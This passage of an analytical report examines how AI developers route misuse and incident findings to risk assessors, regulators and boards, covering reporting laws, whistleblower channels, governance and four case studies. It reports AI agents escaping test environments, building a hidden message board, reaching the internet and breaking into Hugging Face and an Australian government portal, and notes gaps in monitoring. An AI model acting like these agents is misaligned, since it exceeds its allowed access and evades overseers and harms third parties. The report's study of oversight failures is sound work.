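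| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

California defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are deaths or injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

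Only the fourth part applies before anyone is harmed, and it covers models rather than their users. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

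Most of the misuse that investigators find therefore falls outside the California law. Fraud, propaganda, surveillance and conventional weapons, such as the rockets in Yemen, aren't on the list. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably not count, because people made the important decisions and nobody has claimed damage on that scale. If a novice got real help with a pathogen, that would arguably be the most important finding an investigator could report to a risk assessor, but it would not be a critical safety incident if the developer banned the account before anyone was hurt. New York amended its act to follow California's approach closely, so its shorter deadline probably won't apply to many more misuse cases.

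The EU's rules cover more incidents, including a single death or a serious cyberattack. A developer must report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed, even without proof. A customer's successful hacking campaign could qualify. But the EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm to have occurred, so it leaves out the case of the novice whom the developer stopped in time.

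These deadlines force someone to escalate. An investigator who delays reporting a case may put the company in breach, so a sensible legal department will insist on hearing about any case that might have to be reported. The case then goes from the investigator to the lawyers and on to a regulator, but it may never reach the risk assessors. Under its incident plan, OpenAI analyses whether it must report an incident and then gathers the necessary information for the authorities. Its promise to reassess a model after a serious incident is separate.

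Developers can face lawsuits as well as reporting duties. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Inc. Russia reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking unfair-competition law and creating a continuing threat to public safety, and that the public had not heard about most of the incidents. OpenAI may still have met its reporting deadlines, because many of the incidents may have fallen outside the reporting definitions, and SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests.

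### What staff can do when nobody responds

If an investigator at Anthropic reports a serious case and hears nothing, the formal alternative is the company's noncompliance policy, which lets staff report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and forbids retaliation. Anthropic updated the noncompliance policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version in March. Anthropic says the update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Since October 2024, the scaling policy has also let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report is about the officer.

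The informal route may be more useful here, because an investigator who is unsure whether a colleague's silence breaks any rule can ask without accusing anyone. But the scaling policy doesn't require anyone to send misuse findings to the people who write the Risk Report, so failing to send one is probably not a violation, and the inquiry could end there.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy if they suspect a violation or object to how the company is implementing the framework. The second ground is broader, and an investigator could use it to complain that nobody had considered a case. Fried and Sabin report that the disclosure process for misalignment has a separate route, which lets employees go to senior leadership if they think OpenAI should publish an incident but are overruled.

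SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

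An investigator who specialises in biological weapons would probably qualify for California's protection, but one who works on scams might not, because scams have little to do with critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a company that bans an account correctly and never revisits its risk rating has usually broken no law. These protections suit someone who knows of a cover-up better than someone who needs a colleague to read a memo, and few people would risk their career to get a threat model revised.

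### Contained, closed and forgotten

The process is weakest when the response team closes the incident. Imagine that on Tuesday investigators find a customer with no scientific training using a new jailbreak to get detailed help with a toxin. They ban the account within the hour, engineers patch the classifier by Friday, and the lawyers conclude that nobody was hurt and the company has nothing to report. Reviewers explain why the classifier missed the jailbreak and assign two repairs. Everyone has done their job, and the team closes the incident as contained.

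Nobody has asked how far the customer got, or whether the current risk assessment assumed that such a customer would get stuck much earlier. Neither Anthropic's rapid-response procedure nor OpenAI's incident plan, as published, requires anyone to ask these questions before closing the case. Staff may well ask them anyway, especially after a frightening incident, but they could also skip them because they will be tired and the incident will look like a success.

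A developer could require the risk assessors to sign off on every incident before it closes, but that would swamp them, since most incidents have no bearing on a rating. Limiting the requirement to the highest severity levels would reduce the load but could miss important evidence, because severity measures how urgently the company must act, not how much the assessors could learn. For example, if an honest student got astonishingly good help from the model with a difficult experiment, the response team would rate the case at the lowest level, if it opened an incident at all. Yet that case could be the best evidence all year that the model is more capable than the assessors thought.

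## Where have hand-offs failed?

A warning can fail to change anything for four reasons: nobody notices it, someone notices it but doesn't understand it, someone understands it but doesn't pass it on, or someone passes it on too late. Each needs a different remedy. For example, better monitoring helps when nobody has noticed a problem, but not when a dozen people have already read about the case and argued over it.

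Most of the public evidence comes from four cases. Models caused three of them, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Only the fourth, in which OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people, began with misuse. In each case, a warning didn't reach someone who could act on it. None is exactly a case of misuse investigators failing to tell risk assessors what they had found, but the reasons the warnings didn't get through would apply to misuse findings too.

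### Nobody noticed: Anthropic's test breaches

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic didn't discover it for about three months.

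Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to begin reviewing transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic had put a lot of effort into security that spring, including moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it concedes that its monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

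The arrangement also split the work between Anthropic, which supplied the model, and another organisation, which ran the environment. Each could have assumed that the other was watching the network traffic, although neither has said publicly that it assumed this.

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, an AI security firm, had seen anything odd in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected outbound traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading them. By his account, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed whether anyone saw a sign of trouble, and had not fully explained its rules for escalating incidents to leadership and reporting them to governments and affected parties. He gave the company until 15 September to respond.

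The answers affect how to classify the case. If an engineer noticed strange traffic in May and dismissed it, Anthropic's new real-time monitoring addresses only part of the problem. By Anthropic's own account, though, this was a failure to look, like the eleven months when its biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic.

### Noticed but not understood: the warning before the Hugging Face attack

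According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that models were reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages.

OpenAI had two more chances to recognise the problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

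On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents caused an Artifactory outage. Responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents had internet access again a day later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

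In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July. But the responders to the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen signs of it in May, which suggests poor internal communication. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, removing the most visible sign of it.

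Casar's letter describes OpenAI as acknowledging that the significance of the May sighting "was not escalated". OpenAI's own wording is narrower, and would fit whether the team in May understood what it had seen and kept quiet, told someone who did nothing, or thought it was a curiosity. The June alert is easier to classify because the responders had the main technical facts and judged that the run could continue.

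The outside review of the incident did not verify OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents behaved, mostly from 7 July onwards. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. The June alert fell within those dates, but OpenAI's investigation process and the accuracy of its report were both out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what was missed. Companies rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so what OpenAI reported is probably true, but it also decided how much to disclose.

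OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It has promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause the work. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they are paged about a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would have mattered a great deal on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it.

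The rule may take some time to work in practice, since OpenAI published it less than a month before the slow shutdown of 20 September. Like the company's disclosure deadlines, it covers misbehaving models, not misuse.

### Passed on late: the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also broke into Australian government websites in June. In the most serious case, an agent asked to research medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

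Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
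| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing old training and evaluation runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | Nobody new, because the email sits unread |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | The agency's cybersecurity team |
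| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | More agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The office of Katy Gallagher, Minister for Government Services |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells colleagues across the government | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

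News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Nobody noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and the Australian government accounted for the last nine. The clearest failure was in the 29 days in between, when OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident but had not told the victim. The documents do not establish which OpenAI executives knew in August.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). To explain what had gone wrong, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). When committee members asked why it had not gone to ministers, he said staff had thought of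 the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

The second reason is that OpenAI's email described the event as a "security vulnerability", and a public inbox is a normal place to report a software flaw. But the important fact was that an AI model had broken into a government system on its own initiative, and people who handle software flaws weren't the only ones who needed to know that. The way staff classified the event determined who would hear about it. Misuse cases filed only by the rule the user broke could likewise fail to reach everyone who needs to know about them.

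Australian officials then did something similar. Services Australia marked the incident, the country's first known breach by an AI agent, as low impact and concentrated on the flaw. The AI Safety Institute, whose job is to understand the risks of AI, was among the last to hear about the breach. On 19 September, somebody in Gallagher's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. The security chief replied that it had not, because it had so far focused on verifying and fixing the problem.

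Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information. The week before, it had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is only one case, and OpenAI was preparing to face a parliamentary committee at the time. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

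### Understood but not passed on: the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. This is the clearest public test of a hand-off from the staff who enforce a developer's usage rules. Software flagged the account, and the people who read the messages disagreed about who else should know.

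The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, citing anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* repeats the Journal's report that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that also cites the Journal, reports that some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

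Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have since sued OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). Some plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to call the police (Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). OpenAI denies this.

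OpenAI says it considered referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to police but found that the case fell short of its 2025 threshold, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also says it tries not to over-enforce, because unannounced police visits to someone's home can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026)).

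Those are good reasons for having a threshold. Plenty of people write about violence without planning any, and reporting them all would send armed officers to the homes of novelists and people in distress. But a rule that requires imminence will tend to exclude anyone who takes months to act. The shooting took place eight months after the ban, so OpenAI can fairly argue that nothing was imminent in June. Because OpenAI has not published the messages, outsiders can't judge whether its leaders applied the rule reasonably.

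The hand-off inside the company seems to have worked better here than in the other three cases. If the Journal's sources are right, the warning reached people with authority, and they made a deliberate decision. The hand-off from the company to outsiders failed. The only options anyone has described were to ban the account, or to ban it and call the police.

OpenAI employees had worried enough about the user to debate calling the police, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI's lawyers have told the court that use of the account averaged about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.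 Because those figures extend well past the June ban, at least some of the messages must have come from the second account.

Information also moved slowly after the shooting. The British Columbia government says OpenAI met provincial officials the next day, at a previously scheduled meeting, and did not mention the account. OpenAI asked the province for a police contact the day after that (SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*). The employees at the meeting may not have known about the account, which would itself be a small hand-off failure.

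Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives, and the company then wrote to him that if it found the same account today, it would refer it to the police. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases, and that the referral criteria allow for users who never discuss a target, a method or a time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

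OpenAI told Solomon that it had been refining its criteria over the past several months. If some of the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI had a record of the account and a rule under which it would have reported it, but nobody had applied the rule to the account. Public descriptions of the letter do not date each change or mention any review of old bans. A developer that changes a rule like this should review the cases it decided under the old one, for the same reason it should reopen a risk rating when an assumption behind it fails.

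The new criteria fix a safeguard, but the case had no obvious route to a risk assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harm to thousands of people, and one person with a gun would be likely to harm far fewer. Still, the case showed that a user under serious suspicion could get around a ban for months, which matters to anyone who relies on bans as evidence that a model is safe to sell.

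Official inquiries have not yet established who made the decision or what they had read. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). In California, OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. It also wants the full account history to stay sealed, saying its release could harm the police investigation. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear a request to open the records.

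### Which explanations fit?

Unclear ownership fits the Hugging Face case best, and it is roughly OpenAI's own diagnosis. The company says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. The responders in July correctly treated the incident as a server compromise, but nobody was responsible for asking why the agents were talking to each other. The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team can't be the cause, since it came at the end of July, after the attack. Unclear ownership explains less about Tumbler Ridge, where somebody clearly did make a decision.

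The volume of material is a good explanation for warnings nobody saw. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of runs, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic describes a related problem in training, where by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than its staff could check the ones its monitors had flagged, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives. Misuse reviewers who handle thousands of alerts probably make the same mistake. But volume does not excuse the June alert or the Tumbler Ridge decision, because in both cases people were already looking at the right item.

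Privacy matters in only one of the four cases. There, it is a serious reason for OpenAI not to call the police about a customer, but a much weaker reason not to tell its own risk assessors, who can work from a summary with the name removed.

The evidence that secrecy has caused hand-offs to fail is thinner. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so few people may have been able to recognise what it was doing. OpenAI has not said that this contributed. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three call that a pretext and say the dismissals are having a chilling effect on former colleagues (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Whoever is right,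 the dispute could make staff warier of sending awkward findings to other teams.

OpenAI's opponents tend to blame commercial pressure. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem that all the main laboratories face (tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*), which may be true but does not address the allegation. The decision to resume cyber evaluations two days after finding a compromised server looks hurried, but no public document gives the reason for it, and no court has ruled on the claims about Tumbler Ridge. Such pressure is seldom written down, so the lack of direct evidence shouldn't count for much either way, though the lawsuits may produce some.

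### Whose failures become public?

OpenAI's appearance in three of the four cases doesn't show that it is three times as careless as Anthropic, or that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have no such failures. A company that publishes a 37-page account of its own mistakes gives critics much more to quote than a company that publishes nothing. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site, which is more useful than hearing nothing from a developer about whether it looked.

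Developers' candour only partly explains why these failures are known, because outsiders forced much of the information into the open. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Australia's prime minister revealed the breaches of government websites, and a newspaper's sources revealed the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account. The public record therefore overrepresents failures with a victim who could complain.

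That probably explains why it contains so little misuse. When a model misbehaves in a test, the developer can replay the logs months later. A lost misuse finding usually comes to light only if somebody gets hurt and the police trace the harm back to an account. If an investigator never mentioned that a novice had made surprising progress with a pathogen, and the novice then lost interest, nobody outside the company would hear about it, and the people who wrote the risk assessment might not either.

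## What do boards and trustees get to see?

Directors mostly learn about misuse from the executives they oversee. If a finding never reaches the risk assessors, the board probably won't hear of it either, so directors won't know to ask about it. A board's ability to address this depends on whether it has the right to demand information, whether it gets regular reports without asking, and what action it can take if it is dissatisfied with them.

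A board may have access to company files, regular safety reports or a practical way to respond without having all three. Some boards are entitled to see any file in the company but regularly receive only financial results. Others get a long safety report every quarter but can respond only by dismissing the chief executive, which few directors would do over a single case.

### What reaches Anthropic's board and trust

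Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust get each Risk Report once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Since version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026), Anthropic has also had a formal duty to brief the trust regularly. Under the current policy, these briefings cover plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, mitigations and risk analyses.

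Misuse findings aren't on that list. Anthropic counts threat intelligence as a mitigation, so an executive could describe a serious case under that heading, or could just tell the trustees that the threat intelligence team is doing well. Anthropic also doesn't define "regularly".

The policy requires Anthropic to update the board, but not the trust, every quarter on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including reports it could not substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. These reports are valuable because they come from employees who may disagree with the Risk Report. But keeping a misuse finding from the risk assessors probably doesn't breach the policy, so a complaint about that might never appear in the quarterly update.

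Trustees may learn more through informal channels. Weinberg, a business reporter, cites an unnamed person who says trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The same person says trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and hold no shares in the company.

The trust's other new power is to request an outside review of a Risk Report, or a single section of one, and approve the reviewers. Trustees could therefore have an independent biologist check only the chapter on weapons. The reviewers would see almost the whole report without redactions and would have to judge whether it contained enough information to assess the risks. The biologist could reasonably ask what the misuse investigators had found.

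The trust had not asked for a review of the August report when The Next Web wrote about it, and does not appear to have announced a request since. The policy allows private reviews, so the trust may have asked for one without outsiders knowing.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its investor prospectus describes the trust's powers. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust holds one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors.

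The trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself. Its majority depends on a fourth, whom it nominates, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trustees and founders disagreed about a risk, the trustees could therefore replace only three directors.

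The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees Anthropic has announced include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They have a lot of experience running institutions, but Bernanke, at least, does not specialize in malware or pathogens.

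These powers are poorly suited to responding to a misuse finding. Trustees who thought Anthropic had underestimated the danger from novices could argue with the executives, request a review or start replacing directors, but the policy doesn't let them order the company to change a rating or withdraw a model. They can seldom block a Risk Report either, since it normally needs only the two executives' approval.

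Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that may be a better place for such findings. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan is a physician-scientist whom the trust appointed to the board. He could probably understand a misuse case involving a virus better than most directors. The committee's usefulness depends largely on whether executives have to bring it serious misuse cases, which The Standard does not report.

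### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power over models than Anthropic's trust. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would be independent and chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's leaders would brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases, and they could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

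The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments from OpenAI. The committee would belong to the foundation. It could require safety measures, or even halt a release, when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have allowed the release. On safety and security, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

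The committee's freedom from the thresholds is useful when misuse is found. If investigators told the committee that untrained customers were getting dangerous help from a model OpenAI had rated below High, it could demand stronger protections without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group to reconsider the rating. The committee can only do this if someone informs it of the misuse.

OpenAI came closest to promising this in its 2024 announcement, which said that the committee and the board would regularly get reports on technical assessments of its models and on monitoring after release. Reports on monitoring would naturally include misuse cases, but OpenAI could also keep its promise by sending only figures, such as the number of accounts closed and the percentage of harmful requests blocked, without describing any particular user. OpenAI has not said whether it sends cases or figures.

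Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee may also require reports from OpenAI's leaders. The undertakings allow Kolter to attend the company's board meetings and require that he get whatever safety and security information its directors get, which helps him find out what to ask about. He does not sit on that board, which gives him some distance from the company's commercial plans, but the committee's other three members did when the reorganisation took effect.

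Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press soon after the reorganisation that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so.

### What OpenAI's previous board heard

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later, after what TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes as a pressure campaign by Microsoft and employees with valuable shares in the company.

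Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, explained her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, they could hardly know how well those processes worked or what might need to change.

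OpenAI disputed this account of the dismissal. Its new chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

Both accounts could be largely true. WilmerHale examined why the directors fired Altman, and a board can lose trust in an executive without objecting to any particular product. Toner complained about what the board could know. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so the public can't check her specific claims about safety processes against the full review.

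If Toner is right, the directors were legally entitled to the information but didn't get it, because they depended on one person to tell them what existed. Their strongest power, firing the chief executive, was also very hard to use. They would need solid evidence to defend the decision, and by her account the chief executive controlled much of it.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The boards of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta oversee far larger businesses and have to divide their attention among misuse of AI models, tax, competition law and many other issues.

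Alphabet relies mainly on its Audit and Compliance Committee, which reviews the company's major risks, including data security and legal compliance. In 2024, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management proposed adding AI to the duties listed in the committee's charter. Alphabet opposed the idea, arguing that its existing oversight was enough, and the proposal failed. The committee can still discuss AI misuse, but the proposal would have made the subject harder to leave off the agenda.

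The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board oversees responsible AI. That is clearer than Alphabet's arrangement, but "responsible AI" also includes fairness, privacy and accessibility, so the committee could spend a whole meeting on those without discussing a case of misuse.

The most relevant wording comes from Meta's board and predates the company's Llama models. In 2018, after Russian operatives had used Facebook to try to influence an American election, the company expanded the duties of what became its Audit and Risk Oversight Committee. It required executives to review with the committee the main ways people could use Facebook's services to cause harm and what the company was doing to prevent it. If a charter at Anthropic or OpenAI contained that duty, investigators could expect at least a summary of their work to reach directors regularly.

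A duty like that doesn't guarantee that directors will act. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Most of these companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are Delaware corporations, though Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports central risks to them, and they must not ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders who think directors have breached it can sue them on the company's behalf.

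| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Caremark* (1996) | A healthcare company paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referrals | The judge approved a modest settlement because the claim against the directors was weak |
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people | The shareholders' claim could proceed |
| *Boeing* (2021) | Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people | The claim against the directors could proceed; they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid |
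| *SolarWinds* (2022) | Hackers got into customers' systems through the company's software | The judge dismissed the claim |

Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was one of its most important risks. According to the complaint, its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had seen alarming test results in the years before the deaths. The board's minutes recorded none of these results, only some favourable news about safety. Blue Bell answered that it complied with food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the directors had to try to monitor food safety themselves.

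The SolarWinds case is closer to AI misuse because criminals caused the harm through a product that the company had sold to its customers. The directors had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, and the full board then went more than two years without discussing it. The judge was unimpressed but dismissed the claim because the directors had some system for overseeing cybersecurity, had not deliberately ignored a warning and had not let the company break the law.

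### Could shareholders sue over misuse?

Suppose that over six months a developer's investigators ban several customers with no scientific training who got surprisingly far towards making a toxin. Nobody tells the risk assessors or the board. Then another customer succeeds, people die, the company loses a large sum in lawsuits, and its shareholders sue the directors.

A court would first have to decide whether misuse was a central risk for the company, and a developer would struggle to deny that it was. For example, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that people can use AI to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports.

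Next, the shareholders might try to show that the board made no real attempt to monitor that risk. Anthropic's directors would have a good defence, because they have a safety committee and receive a Risk Report every few months. The shareholders could reply that Blue Bell's board also heard about safety. But courts ask whether directors tried in good faith, not whether they designed the monitoring system well, and the judge in the SolarWinds case accepted a system that seems much less extensive than Anthropic's.

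The shareholders could argue instead that the directors had ignored warnings, but in this example nobody gave them any. Awkwardly, once a board has set up a reporting system, the law leaves a director who never hears about a bad case safer from a lawsuit than one who reads about it and does nothing.

The shareholders must also prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even serious carelessness is not enough. The shareholders must usually show, too, that the current board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors responsible for business risks that don't involve breaking the law, and selling a model that a customer misuses is usually legal. New reporting laws may change this a little, because a board that knowingly let its company ignore California's SB 53 would be tolerating lawbreaking.

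For reasons like these, the judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Many of the surviving claims settle, and the money generally goes to the company, not to the people its product harmed.

The threat of a lawsuit may still change what companies do. A cautious lawyer familiar with the Blue Bell case would advise an AI developer to make a committee responsible for misuse, put the subject on its agenda at fixed intervals, keep minutes, and require managers to report serious cases.

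Executives may also have a legal duty to pass warnings on. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might therefore have to take an alarming misuse case to the chief executive or the board, even though the company's own policy doesn't require it. This depends on whether the person is a corporate officer in the legal sense, which the title alone doesn't settle. The trustees owe no Caremark duty because they are not directors.

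### What investors learn

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Nearly a third of its 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks include people using Claude to develop weapons, attack computer systems and break the law in other ways.

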